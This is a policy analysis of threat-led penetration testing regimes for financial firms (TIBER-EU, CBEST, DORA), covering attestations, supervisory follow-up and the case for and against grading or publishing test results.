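| Active attack | Length in calendar days | How much time the testers had, with a legal minimum of 12 weeks |
| Functions in scope | The critical functions that the parties agreed to test | Which parts of the business the test could cover |
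| Functions not tested | Functions in scope that the test did not reach | Where the test provides no evidence |
| Other firms and suppliers | Those whose systems formed part of the test | Whether the test extended beyond the firm itself |
| Testers | Whether the firm used its own staff, and whether it hired a company that did not meet all the requirements | How independent and experienced the testers were |
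| Other authorities | Their names and roles | Who else oversaw or observed the test |
| Documents | The plans and reports that the authority examined | What evidence the authority relied on |

The template's entry for companies that did not meet all the requirements cites an exception in Article 5(3) of the Commission's regulation, but the final version has no such paragraph. The exception is in Article 7(2), and the old number probably comes from a draft.

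The attestation has no field for flags, findings, severity or detection. The invented bank's attestation would state that its payment service was in scope and that outside testers attacked it for 12 weeks. It would not mention the clerk's login, the dismissed alert or the payment that the testers approved. A bank that had stopped the same testers at every step could receive an attestation that was identical except for the bank's name.

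A firm needs a remediation plan to get the attestation, because the plan is one of the documents the authority examines, but it does not have to complete the repairs first. By contrast, certification usually requires an organisation to correct serious faults before it receives the certificate, although some schemes allow extra time.

Article 26 of DORA, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), gives the attestation for threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) a narrower purpose, which is to let authorities recognise one another's tests. Authorities in other countries do not have to judge the bank from the attestation alone, because the lead authority also gives official observers the scope document, the test summary and the remediation plan. They use the attestation to judge whether they can rely on the test behind those documents.

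### Who signs, and when the authority refuses

Before 2025, the firm itself declared that the test had met the framework's core requirements. Under the ECB's 2020 *TIBER-EU Attestation Template*, a member of the firm's board signed a letter to that effect. The board also declared that, to the best of its knowledge, the defenders had not known about the test in advance. The threat intelligence provider and the red team signed annexes about their own work, and the lead authority confirmed to other authorities that it had overseen the test.

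The authority now signs the attestation itself. The attestation therefore carries more weight abroad than when it came from the firm that wants recognition and the companies that firm paid. The authority still depends on what these parties tell it, particularly about secrecy, and bases the attestation on documents that they largely wrote.

Both versions include one yes-or-no decision, on whether to recognise the test. Under the 2020 template, the authority could invalidate a test that did not meet "the requirements and spirit" of the framework, and now it can refuse the attestation. If a large euro area bank does not correct a problem after a warning, the ECB can end the test and require the bank to repeat it. The ECB expects to refuse an attestation only in exceptional cases. If it does, it formally notifies the bank, and the test does not count towards the bank's legal duty.

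The Commission includes refusal of the attestation among the risks in the control team's risk assessment, alongside crashed systems and corrupted data. The ECB tells authorities to check whether the attestation is an administrative decision under their national law, in which case a firm may be able to appeal against it.

A firm can therefore fail to complete a valid test, but it cannot fail the test by losing every flag.

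### Keeping the test manager and the supervisor apart

The Commission's advice that test managers should not supervise the same firm applies only during the test. The Commission calls for the test managers and the firm's supervisors to cooperate closely afterwards, especially on the test summary and the remediation plan, so that the supervisors interpret the findings correctly. A supervisor who saw only that the testers had reached a payment system might not realise that they had needed a clerk's login to do so. If the testing authority and the firm's supervisor are separate institutions, they must share the relevant information.

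At the ECB, the test managers' team belongs to the department that carries out on-site inspections, while a joint team of ECB and national staff supervises each large bank. The test manager is not accountable for the results or the repairs. But the separation is limited even before the test ends, because the ECB consults the supervisory team when it selects the bank and again when it approves the scope. After the test, the supervisory team assesses the results and the remediation plan, uses them in its supervision and follows up.

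In the UK, the Bank of England puts supervisors and cyber specialists on the same team rather than separating the roles. One of CBEST's minimum criteria is that supervisors can oversee the outcomes and remediation plans throughout planning, execution and review. Supervisors also receive immediate notice of problems that matter for their other duties. A UK bank may therefore discuss a flag with its own supervisor the week after testers capture it.

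The European arrangement gives the firm some distance from its supervisor during the attack, but the supervisor still receives the findings, so the arrangement does not protect the firm from their consequences.

### What happens if a firm does not make repairs

The Commission's rules on threat-led tests contain no penalty for leaving a finding open. The pressure to fix findings comes from other parts of DORA and from ordinary financial supervision.

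DORA's general chapter on testing requires all but the smallest firms to have procedures for fixing every issue their tests reveal and methods for checking that they have fully addressed each one. Article 50 lets authorities demand corrective measures, order a firm to end a breach, impose financial measures and publish the firm's name. Where national law allows, they can also penalise members of the firm's management body. DORA sets no standard fine for banks, so the amount depends on national rules.

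An overdue repair is not automatically a breach, because the ECB lets firms postpone repairs for good reasons. To punish a bank, an authority would probably have to show that the bank's procedures were inadequate or that it had disobeyed a specific order. The ECB's general supervisory powers allow it to issue such orders to the large banks, demand that they hold more capital, or restrict their business.

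The Bank of England says that UK regulators follow up a CBEST plan in the same way as any other regulatory initiative, so they can use their ordinary powers. They can require an independent expert to review the firm at the firm's expense, limit what business it may do, or fine it. They can also take action against individual senior managers, which gives the executive named as responsible for a finding a personal reason to make sure it is fixed.

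Three cases show how regulators have used penalties for related failures:

- In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million over an attack two years earlier, in which thieves took £2.26 million. The bank had received a specific warning about this kind of fraud but did not deal with it properly until the attack had begun.
- In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to manage a supplier before the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018.
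- The ECB fined the Spanish bank Abanca more than €3 million for reporting a 2019 cyber incident late.

Neither UK regulators nor the ECB appear to have published a penalty for failing to fix a weakness found in a threat-led test. The closest parallel is the Tesco Bank case, in which the regulator punished the bank for leaving a known weakness open. But customers had already lost money, and the warning did not come from a threat-led test. Firms may usually make the repairs, or supervisors may deal with delays privately. Outsiders cannot tell which, because remediation plans are confidential.

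An authority can also take the milder step of shortening the interval between tests, so a bank with many serious findings could face its next one in less than three years.

### Whether the findings become a grade

The ECB gives each large euro area bank an overall score in its annual supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP), but the score covers much more than cyber security. It runs from 1, the best, to 4. The ECB publishes the average score but not those of individual banks. The average in 2025 was 2.5, slightly better than 2.6 the year before, according to the consultancy iason (2026). Supervisors also imposed legally binding measures on banks where inspections had revealed severe weaknesses.

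The results of threat-led tests feed into this review, and the ECB makes the supervisory team responsible for bringing them into its work. This link is becoming more formal. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes the guidelines for these reviews across the EU, revised them in June. The revised guidelines incorporate DORA, introduce a framework for escalating unresolved problems and tie supervisors' measures more closely to their findings (EBA, 2026). The EBA also lists the Commission's rules on threat-led testing among the laws that support the assessments. It says the new guidelines will apply from January 2027, replacing both the existing review guidelines and a separate set on technology risk.

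None of this provides a formula for turning findings into a score, but a related exercise suggests how the ECB might handle them. In 2024 it ran a stress test of banks' ability to recover from a cyberattack. The results fed into that year's review, and each bank received individual feedback. The ECB (2024) said the results would not affect its guidance on how much extra capital a bank should hold, because the exercise did not focus on capital. The same reasoning could apply to a threat-led test, although the ECB's guide for large banks does not rule out an effect on capital.

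There has also been little time to see what supervisors do with the results, because the Commission's detailed rules only took effect in July 2025. A bank that was notified then and used all the time allowed for preparation and closure would have delivered its first remediation plan in autumn 2026 at the earliest.

The ECB's guide for large banks already uses language a little closer to grading than its general framework does. It calls the test an "effective supervisory tool" whose objective is "not simply to indicate whether or not an SI [significant institution] meets the requirements" but also to show the bank its strengths and weaknesses. The guide does not specify which requirements, and they may be the rules for conducting a test. Even so, a bank's managers could reasonably conclude that their supervisor will judge them on the outcome.

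For these banks, the test is better described as evidence for the overall score than as a grade, because the score also reflects the bank's business model, governance, capital and access to cash. A bank with weak defences and plenty of capital could score better than a well-defended bank that is losing money, so nobody could work out a bank's test result from its score.

CBEST comes closer to an unannounced grade, because the regulator receives the outside companies' scores as well as the findings when it forms its view of the firm's security. A firm that does badly has good reason to worry about that view.

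Neither system sets a fixed consequence for a finding. A critical finding in a bank's payment system does not oblige the bank to stop making payments, and no score automatically triggers a fine or a restriction. The supervisor decides in each case how long a weakness may stay open, and the bank keeps operating with it until then.

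## Arguments for and against withholding a grade

An authority that has tested a bank can decide separately whether to grade the result and whether to publish it, and bank supervisors have tried every combination.

| | Authority publishes each bank's result | Result stays between bank and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | EU stress test of 2014 | US supervisors' ratings after routine examinations |
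| No grade | EU stress test of 2016 | CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA tests |

A stress test calculates how much of a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, would survive a severe recession. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) explain in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* that US supervisors also examine banks and rate them from 1 to 5, and keep the results of those examinations confidential.

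Two objections to grading a threat-led test apply even if only the supervisor sees the grade. A grade gives the firm a reason to make the test easier, and a single test provides too little evidence for a verdict. Only publication creates the risk that attackers, investors or customers will react badly. Accountability to outsiders depends on both whether the test is graded and whether the result is published, because outsiders have to see a result and be able to understand it.

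### How a grade would change the test

The firm makes many of the decisions that determine how hard its test will be. The rules against manipulation cover the worst abuses, such as warning the defenders, but a firm can make a test less useful without breaking any rule. The ECB lets the firm decide whether to give the testers extra information about the people and systems they will attack, and says experience shows that firms gain more from a test when they provide more information. A firm may also add optional systems to the test, such as its backups. If a captured flag meant a fail, a sensible manager would not offer the extra information or add the optional systems.

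A grade would probably also change which testers banks choose. Suppose two companies meet the minimum requirements, but only the first has a reputation for breaking into clients' systems. A bank that wants to find its weaknesses has reason to hire the first company, while a bank that wants to pass has reason to hire the second. Over several years the second company would win more contracts, without any client asking it to go easy.

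After the attack, the test depends on people admitting what they missed. At the invented bank, the analyst who dismissed the gateway alert can best explain why it looked harmless. If that explanation could lower the bank's grade, managers would probably want to review it first, and lawyers might too. The bank would also have more reason to dispute the severity of each finding.

Supervisors have a similar concern about ordinary bank examinations. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns that publishing the results of routine annual examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. But this is an objection to publishing results, and US supervisors already rate banks after these examinations, relying on confidentiality to keep discussions frank. A private grade therefore need not stop firms from being open. It may do more damage in a threat-led test,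 where the testers need the firm's active help as well as truthful answers.

However, removing the grade does not remove the incentive to look good. In the EU's stress tests, banks forecast their losses with their own models, which supervisors then challenge. *Modeling your stress away* combines the models, loans and scenarios from the 2014 and 2016 tests in different ways. On each year's loans and scenarios, that year's models produce lower losses than the other year's models. Banks seem to have fitted their models to each test, although some of the changes may have been ordinary updating. The pattern appears in both years, even though only the 2014 test had a pass mark.

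A likely explanation is that the 2016 results still mattered, because investors could read them and supervisors used them in decisions about capital. A bank's supervisor also takes the findings of a threat-led test into account, so the bank already has some reason to prefer an easy test.

If a pass mark makes one captured flag the difference between passing and failing, a firm near the line will do a great deal to prevent that capture, while a firm far above or below it has little to gain from improving. A detailed list of findings gives every firm a reason to fix one more weakness.

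### Delay and accountability

Without a grade, a firm may lose little money by delaying a fix, since it keeps its customers and its licence while a critical finding stays open. A bank that needs a new €6 million system for approving payments can save money this year by installing it next year, and only the supervisor can make that delay expensive.

The supervisor may hesitate to act, perhaps because it fears disrupting an important bank or having to explain why it tolerated a weakness for two years. Outsiders can't judge whether it is waiting too long because they see neither the findings nor the deadlines.

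Goldstein and Sapra think an underrated reason to publish stress test results is that outsiders could then check how supervisors treated weak banks, even if investors learned nothing new from the results. They suggest that the US stress test of 2009 succeeded largely because supervisors disclosed in advance what a bank needed to pass, what a failing bank would have to do, and what the supervisors would do about it. The first European test, in 2010, lacked the credibility of the US test.

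The 2009 example supports setting a pass mark as well as publishing results, because the mark bound the supervisors as well as the banks. Supervisors who have publicly promised to act on a failure will find it harder to ignore one. Without an agreed threshold, a supervisor with a list of findings can always decide that the firm is making reasonable progress.

But most of this commitment is possible without grading the firm. An authority could set a maximum repair time for each level of severity and escalate automatically when a firm exceeds it. It could also publish how many critical repairs across the sector are overdue, or let a parliamentary committee or national auditor inspect individual cases in confidence. These measures would address delay more directly than a grade, which a firm might receive long before it finished its repairs.

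A grade is also useful inside the firm. A head of security who tells the board that the bank failed will probably get a larger budget than one who presents forty findings and explains which matter. Severity ratings and the scores that accompany a CBEST test help with this, but neither shows whether the bank as a whole is secure enough, which a board may reasonably want to know when deciding how much to spend.

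### What three scenarios can prove

The ECB reminds authorities following up on test results that the tests are "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". A test covers only a small part of the firm, and its results go out of date as the firm installs new software and hires new people.

If the testers run three scenarios whose outcomes are independent, and have the same probability *p* of capturing the flag in each, the probability that they capture nothing is (1 − *p*)³.

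If they capture nothing in any of the three scenarios, the result is still compatible with a *p* of 0.63, meaning that a similar attack would succeed 63% of the time. Statisticians commonly use 95% confidence, which here means ruling out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)³ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.63.

More scenarios lower this upper bound, but slowly.

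| Scenarios without a capture | 95% upper bound on the chance of success per scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A firm that runs one test every three years, with three scenarios per test, would complete its 29th scenario in its tenth test, 27 years after the first. By then it would have replaced most of the systems covered by the early tests.

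Suppose an authority awards a pass to any firm that loses no flag in three scenarios. Suppose also that each scenario succeeds 30% of the time against a weak firm and 5% of the time against a strong one.

| | Weak firm | Strong firm |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 34% | 86% |
| Fails | 66% | 14% |

If half of all firms are weak, a pass lowers the chance that a firm is weak from 50% to 29%, but few people would accept a 29% error rate in a certificate for a payment system. Of the firms that fail, 18% are strong.

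Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the authority allowed one captured flag, fewer than 1% of strong firms would fail, but 78% of weak firms would pass.

Assuming the scenarios are independent makes the test look more informative than it is. The same testers attack the same network in all three scenarios, and one stolen password may open every route. In the extreme case, where all three scenarios always succeed or fail together, the authority learns no more from three than from one. The upper bound after a clean test would be 95%, and the weak firm would pass 70% of the time. A real attacker can also try more often than the testers. Even at the strong firm, an attacker who made 14 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would capture a flag more often than not.

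Testers who capture a flag prove that a path to it exists, and the firm needs no statistics to know it should close that path. The proof may cover only the later part of the path, as at the invented bank, where the testers needed a clerk's login. If the testers capture nothing, they have shown only that they found no path with the methods and time they had.

The best statistical reason for leaving out a grade is that a captured flag does not prove that a firm is weak, because a strong firm also loses a flag in 14% of tests. A test can show for certain that a clerk can read a supervisor's password, but it is an uncertain inference from this that the bank has poor security. A report that lists only findings leaves that inference out.

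The argument is weaker against grades that rest on more than flags. An attack consists of many steps, and the defenders detect or miss each one. If they detected 10 of 40 steps, and the steps were independent, the 95% range for their detection rate would be about 14% to 40%. Real steps are not independent, so the true range is wider, but the result could still distinguish a firm that detects almost no steps from one that detects most of them. An authority could therefore defend a rough detection score more easily than a pass based on three scenarios.

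Leaving out the grade doesn't enlarge the sample either. A supervisor who reads that the testers captured no flags may feel reassured and shift attention to another bank, which is the same mistake as trusting a pass. To prevent this, the report has to state how little a clean result proves. The Bank of England also encourages firms to follow up later by testing promising attack paths that were outside the agreed scope, which would add evidence.

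### When publication helps and when it harms

Publishing a bank's result can do harm because it affects more than one person. Extra information can never hurt one person making one decision, because they can ignore it. Goldstein and Sapra give three reasons why this does not hold for banks: managers change their behaviour when they expect publication, banks rely on imperfect markets to share their risks, and depositors watch one another.

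The benefit of disclosure is market discipline. If investors can see which banks are fragile, they charge those banks more for funding, and managers who expect this take fewer risks. Goldstein and Sapra weigh four drawbacks against this benefit.

The least obvious drawback of publication is that it can destroy insurance. Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, model banks that suffer an additional loss if their capital falls below a critical level, here set at 1. The regulator can forecast part of each bank's capital, but the rest depends on luck. A bank can avoid the risk by selling its asset for what the market expects it to be worth. In the following example, the numbers are invented and the banks don't know their own condition either.

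| Forecast capital of three banks | Average | Regulator publishes nothing | Regulator publishes everything | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8 (normal times) | 1.1 | All three can sell for 1.1 and are safe | The third can get only 0.8 | Publish nothing |
| 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 (bad times) | 0.87 | No bank can sell for 1 | Only the first is safe | High score for the first two, low score for the third |

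In normal times, buyers don't know what the third bank's asset is worth and pay the average price, which protects the bank. Economists call the loss of this protection through disclosure the Hirshleifer effect. In bad times, the average is too low to protect any bank, so the regulator has to reveal something. If it gives the first two banks a high score, buyers learn that the average value of their assets is exactly 1. This saves both banks, whereas full publication would save only one.

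So the best policy in bad times is to grade generously, deliberately giving some weak banks the same grade as strong ones. The result changes if banks know their own condition, because the strongest will refuse to sell at an average price. The regulator then generally needs more than two grades, and under some conditions should publish everything. Goldstein and Leitner's analysis therefore does not support withholding results as a general rule.

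Their mechanism also has little to do with a threat-led test, because a bank can trade away some of the risk in its loans but not a vulnerability in its payment system. Cyber insurance is the closest equivalent. It pays for some of the damage but doesn't keep the intruder out.

The second drawback, short-sighted management, is a more serious concern for cyber security. Goldstein and Sapra borrow a model in which managers choose between a project that pays early and one that is worth more in the long run. Outsiders see early income but can't tell which project produced it. Shareholders who plan to sell soon want a high price now, so more frequent publication can push managers towards the worse project. A bank that expects a published cyber grade could similarly spend its budget on defending against the tricks testers commonly use and postpone a five-year redesign of its network. A private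 grade could have the same effect if bonuses or the supervisor's treatment depended on it.

The third risk of publishing results is panic. Depositors care about what other depositors will do, so they may all react to a public result even if each has private reasons to think the bank is sound. Goldstein and Sapra therefore advise regulators to announce the corrective measures alongside bad news, and to publish individual results only when they are as precise and reliable as possible. A pass mark that fails 14% of strong firms would not meet that standard.

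The fourth drawback of publishing results is that traders then have less reason to research banks, so regulators learn less from market prices. This hardly matters for a threat-led test, because traders know almost nothing about the inside of a bank's network. Goldstein and Sapra's reasoning implies that publishing information that traders lack does no damage of this kind.

Publishing the results of threat-led tests carries a further risk that the stress test models leave out. Unlike a recession, a criminal can use the results to target the weakest bank. Until a bank has finished its repairs, even a "fail" with no technical detail would tell attackers that an attack there is likely to succeed. This supports delaying publication or combining the results of many firms, but it is no reason to withhold a grade from the firm and its supervisor.

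Authorities also have to decide how much firms should know about the test itself. Goldstein and Sapra advise against giving banks the full specification of the supervisor's model, so that banks don't simply prepare for the test. Leitner and Williams (2017), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show that too much secrecy may lead a bank to avoid worthwhile investments as well as bad ones, because it doesn't know what will make it fail. By the same reasoning, an authority that set a pass mark for threat-led tests would have a reason to disclose it to firms.

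### Europe drops its pass mark

The EBA's question-and-answer document *2016 EU-wide stress test* (2016) explains why the agency dropped its pass mark. The EBA had designed its 2011 and 2014 tests to find banks that were short of capital and make them immediately raise more. To pass in 2014, a bank needed capital of at least 5.5% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of the simulated recession. After five years of raising capital, banks averaged more than 13%, so the EBA considered a crisis test less relevant.

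The EBA presented the final method for its stress test on 24 February 2016, and Central Banking's *EBA unveils 2016 stress test methodology* (2016) reported the same day that there would be no single pass or fail level. The results for 51 banks followed on 29 July.

Supervisors used these results in their annual reviews of each bank, and could restrict dividends or set guidance on how much extra capital the bank should hold. The EBA also allowed them to use internal benchmarks, so some supervisors may have kept a private pass mark after the public one was dropped.

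The EBA still published each bank's results, with more than 16,000 data points per bank according to the EBA's *EU-wide stress testing 2016* (2016). Anyone could compare a bank's published capital with the old 5.5% threshold. Readers could identify the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena as the weakest without a "fail" grade, because its capital was below zero after the simulated recession. The bank announced a rescue plan on the day of the results and needed money from the Italian state the following year.

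GlobalCapital's *Stress tests are too relaxed* still complained that the results would be much harder to understand without a threshold. Money and Banking's *Are European stress tests stressful enough?* objected to the scenarios because those for the UK were milder than the Bank of England's. *Modeling your stress away* also finds that the 2016 scenario produced lower losses than the 2014 scenario for the same loans and models. The EBA had therefore changed the test's difficulty as well as removing the grade, which makes the 2014 and 2016 tests hard to compare.

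Investors still learned something from the ungraded results. *Do stress tests matter?*, by Georgescu, Gross and colleagues, found that disclosures from the 2014 and 2016 exercises contained new information, which changed market prices. *The Certification Role of the EU-Wide Stress Testing Exercises*, by Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques (2022), covered 2014 to 2021, most of it without a pass mark. It found that publication helped the stock market distinguish good banks from bad ones, with only a small effect for banks in the middle. Both studies support publishing detailed results, but neither isolates the effect of removing the grade.

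Kok and colleagues found that banks in the ungraded 2016 exercise later reduced their credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay, relative to banks outside it. The reduction was larger at banks that supervisors had examined more intrusively during the test, judging by the number, length and potential impact of their exchanges. This is probably the most useful evidence for threat-led tests, because it suggests that close supervision can change a bank without a pass mark. But the study compared tested banks with untested ones, so it doesn't show whether a pass mark would have changed the tested banks more. Those banks also knew that investors would see their results, which is not the case in CBEST or TIBER-EU.

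### The US Federal Reserve ends a public objection

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) gave up a different kind of verdict, the qualitative objection. In its annual review of large banks' capital plans, the Fed ran a numerical test of whether each bank would have enough capital after a severe recession. It also judged how well the bank measured its risks and planned its capital. If the Fed found that planning inadequate, it could publicly reject the bank's plan on that ground and restrict its payments to shareholders, even if the bank had passed the numerical test. Citigroup received a qualitative objection in 2014.

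On 6 March 2019 the Fed announced that it would end the qualitative objection for most of the large banks still subject to it, starting with that year's review. It had already exempted smaller and simpler banks in 2017. Banks newer to the exercise remained subject to the objection until they had taken part for four years and passed in the fourth. The Fed said it made the change because most large banks had become much better at planning their capital. It continued to assess their planning, but through ordinary supervision, which is confidential.

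The Fed's case is closer to threat-led testing than the EBA's, because the Fed had been grading the quality of a bank's people and procedures. The Fed also removed the grade and the public result together. Outsiders could apply their own pass mark to the 2016 European numbers, but they had no comparable numbers for the quality of a US bank's planning. If a bank's planning got worse after 2019, they would have had to rely on the Fed to notice and act.

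The effect of the 2019 decision is hard to measure because the pandemic changed both the economy and the tests a year later. In 2020 the Fed also replaced the pass mark in the numerical test with an individual capital requirement, calculated partly from each bank's result. A bank that does worse now has to hold more capital, within limits. The result still has an automatic consequence, but without a pass or fail grade banks have less reason to dispute results near a threshold. A threat-led test produces no comparable number from which an authority could calculate a requirement.

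In June 2020, the Fed caused a separate dispute by planning not to publish individual banks' results from an additional analysis of the pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, argued that this would weaken the credibility of the whole programme, because disclosure is the main point of a supervisory stress test. Their argument applies only in part to CBEST and TIBER-EU. A stress test is meant to reassure investors about a bank's capital, and it can't do that if the results are secret. A threat-led test can help a bank find and repair its weaknesses even if no outsider sees the result, provided someone makes sure the repairs happen.

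## What the published results of ungraded tests show

Published results show that threat-led tests find serious weaknesses at large financial firms, but not how much safer the firms become afterwards or whether a grade would have made a difference. UK regulators publish a review of CBEST findings each year, while European authorities publish general lessons and a few figures on how many firms they have tested. The authorities don't name the firms, and they reveal little about how many flags the testers captured.

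### Thirteen UK tests in 2025

The Bank of England's review for 2025, published in January 2026, covers 13 CBEST tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure such as clearing houses. It groups the weaknesses that testers exploited into five areas:

- **Infrastructure and data:** badly configured or unpatched systems, and weak encryption of stored data.
- **Identity and access:** weak passwords, passwords stored as readable text, and accounts with more rights than their users need.
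- **Detection and response:** monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack or the removal of data.
- **Networks:** too few barriers around critical systems, including between development systems and live ones.
- **Staff:** employees who fell for phishing emails or kept passwords in spreadsheets and open folders, and help desks that hardly checked who was calling.

The supervisor's password in the invented bank's shared folder would have been a typical finding.

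The 2025 review is also the first to classify the testers' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The catalogue groups techniques by tactic, the aim they serve, such as getting in or moving between systems. The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. This total must include repeats, because the catalogue has far fewer than 469 tactics.

This is the most specific number in the review, but it's a poor measure of how good the defences were because the Bank doesn't report how many attempts failed. The defences were nearly useless if the testers made 500 attempts, but stopped nine out of ten if the testers made 5,000. The review also doesn't report how many successes led to a flag or depended on a leg-up. A firm that let the testers through 30 early steps and stopped them just before the payment system would add 30 to the total, even though its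 most important defence worked.

### Which weaknesses recur

CBEST began in 2014, but its public record is much shorter. The regulators put one letter online in January 2023, the Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023). Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), a law firm's commentary from later that year, nevertheless says that the regulators had previously shared results only with participating firms. The letter reports more than 350 findings from 14 firms, or about 25 per firm. These findings can't be compared with the 469 tactics of 2025, because a finding is a weakness and testers can use one weakness for several tactics.

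The table compares the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) with its reviews for 2024 and 2025.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or carelessly stored passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive access rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Badly configured systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly separated networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps in monitoring | Yes, mainly missing logs | Yes | Yes |
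| Staff open to deception, or revealing details online | Yes, mainly details online | Yes | Yes |
| No second login factor on important systems | Yes | Yes | Second factor recommended, but its absence not listed |
| Weak protection of stored data | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Difficulty containing intruders after detection | Shortage of specialist staff | Yes | Not listed |

Six of the nine weaknesses appear every year. American Banker read the UK results as a sign of "the persistence of basic security gaps" even at the most heavily regulated institutions.

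A "yes" in the table doesn't show how many firms had the weakness, so a problem that fell from twelve firms to four could look unchanged. A missing entry doesn't prove that firms solved the problem either, because the Bank of England described commonly identified weaknesses in 2024 but the most significant ones in 2025. The 2023 review also listed examples of good practice, such as passwords that resisted cracking and security staff who removed the testers before they could affect an important service. The two later reviews have no such lists, which makes them read worse than the first regardless of how firms' security changed.

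### Why the same weaknesses keep appearing

Some firms may be fixing the symptom but not the cause, as the invented bank would if it only deleted the password file. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often do this, and that poor records of a firm's systems or weak oversight of its suppliers lead to recurring vulnerabilities. But the reviews don't report how many findings repeated one from an earlier test of the same firm.

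The group of firms tested also changes from year to year. Suppose regulators test 39 firms for the first time, 13 each year, and every firm then fixes all its weaknesses. The first three annual reviews would still list the same weaknesses, because every firm in them would be new to the test. This explanation works less well for the largest UK banks, which have probably had several tests since 2014.

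The Bank publishes its reviews so that other firms can fix the same weaknesses without waiting for a test. If firms tested for the first time in 2025 still had the problems described in 2023, the earlier review had not helped them enough.

Stronger attackers could explain some of the gaps in detection, since testers imitate current threats and attackers keep finding new ways to hide. They hardly explain passwords stored in spreadsheets, which an intruder could have read just as easily in 2014. Stronger attackers may become a more important explanation in later reviews. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, says in its *Financial Infrastructure Report 2026* that new AI models such as Claude Mythos make it possible to find and exploit software flaws faster and on a larger scale.

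A large firm can also fix most instances of a weakness and still have it reported. For example, a bank with 50,000 user accounts might start with 500 that have easily guessed passwords and reduce that number to five. Testers who try a few common passwords on every account could still get in, and the annual review would again list weak passwords, although the bank had removed 99% of them. *TIBER-DE* (Sinn, 2022), a presentation from the German central bank's testing team, reports that testers succeeded this way in several cases with the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" (German for "Summer21").

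Recurring findings are weak evidence that firms fail to make repairs, because a list of weaknesses without counts would look much the same whether firms were improving quickly, slowly or not at all. But they do show that some large firms still have basic weaknesses more than ten years after CBEST began.

In 2023, the Bank of England found that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. This is the best sign in these reviews that security work helps, but it compares strong firms with weak ones at one point in time. It suggests that good defences work, but not that earlier tests produced them.

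### Scores above target

In 2025 the firms rated their own threat intelligence above target in all four areas: governance, planning, day-to-day intelligence operations, and the intelligence team's support for work such as incident response. The testers still got into these firms by exploiting weak passwords and tricking help desk staff.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. In the same review, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of the criminal group Scattered Spider, which talks help desks into resetting passwords. A firm can know about this tactic and still have a help desk that resets passwords for strangers. In that case, the high score measures knowledge that the help desk staff lack.

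The 2025 review doesn't include the scores, the targets, or who set the targets, which matters because a firm can easily beat a low target.

The change since earlier years is another reason for caution. Intelligence operations were among the weakest areas in 2023 and 2024, but most firms considered them their strongest in 2025. Firms may have improved that much in a year, but the participants had probably changed, and the scoring tool may have too. Its fourth area was called "resilience" in the earlier reviews and "functional management" in 2025.

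Denmark's central bank collects similar evidence through a survey of financial firms, which it ran in 2025 for the fifth time since 2016. Danmarks Nationalbank's *FSOR 2025* (2026), the annual report of a forum for the Danish financial sector, says the answers indicate generally high resilience, but also that firms rate themselves and nobody verifies the answers. Denmark has run threat-led tests since 2019, so the central bank could compare each tested firm's answers with the findings from its test and publish how often firms overrate themselves.

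### What European authorities have published

The ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023) reports that the EU had passed 100 tests by April 2023. Around that time, sixteen central banks had teams to oversee TIBER tests, according to *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, an interview published by the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars. These figures measure activity and don't separate first tests from repeats.

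The Netherlands and Belgium provide more detail on coverage:

- **Netherlands:** Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019), in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, describe a pilot round in 2017 in which the Dutch central bank tested itself as well. By October 2019 every institution that the authorities had designated as critical to the financial system had completed a test. All of them were due for a second one between 2019 and 2021, when the programme would also expand to large insurers and pension institutions.
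- **Belgium:** Jooris (2023), in *Threat‑Intelligence‑Based Ethical Red Teaming in Belgium (TIBER‑BE)*, reports that all firms in the programme's initial scope had a test within three years. The second round includes additional firms, and Jooris expects those with experience to accept more thorough tests.

Retesting the same firms is the most direct way to see whether their security has improved, but both papers came out too early to report the results of the second round. If later tests are more thorough, they may also produce more findings even at firms whose security has improved.

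Jooris adds that all the Belgian tests so far "can be deemed successful". This probably refers to how the tests ran rather than how well the firms defended themselves. The German central bank uses the word in that sense. Sinn explains that it attests that a test was completed successfully, although a firm can neither pass nor fail.

Denmark and Sweden have both run tests since 2019. Danmarks Nationalbank (2021) based a decision about its programme on "good experiences with the tests", and its current programme page, *TIBER-DK/TLPT*, emphasises what firms learn. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, says that tests can give firms a better picture of their capacity. These statements reasonably describe the tests' purpose but include no measurements.

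The German and Norwegian authorities reveal more about what the testers found. Sinn reports that each German test uses three to five scenarios. Employees were too helpful to strangers, left doors open while they smoked, and sometimes identified an intruder in the building but let the person go. Where logins needed only a password, testers could reach internal systems. Sinn concludes more generally that detecting an attack does not mean repelling it. In 2024, UK regulators also found that firms detected the testers but could not contain them.

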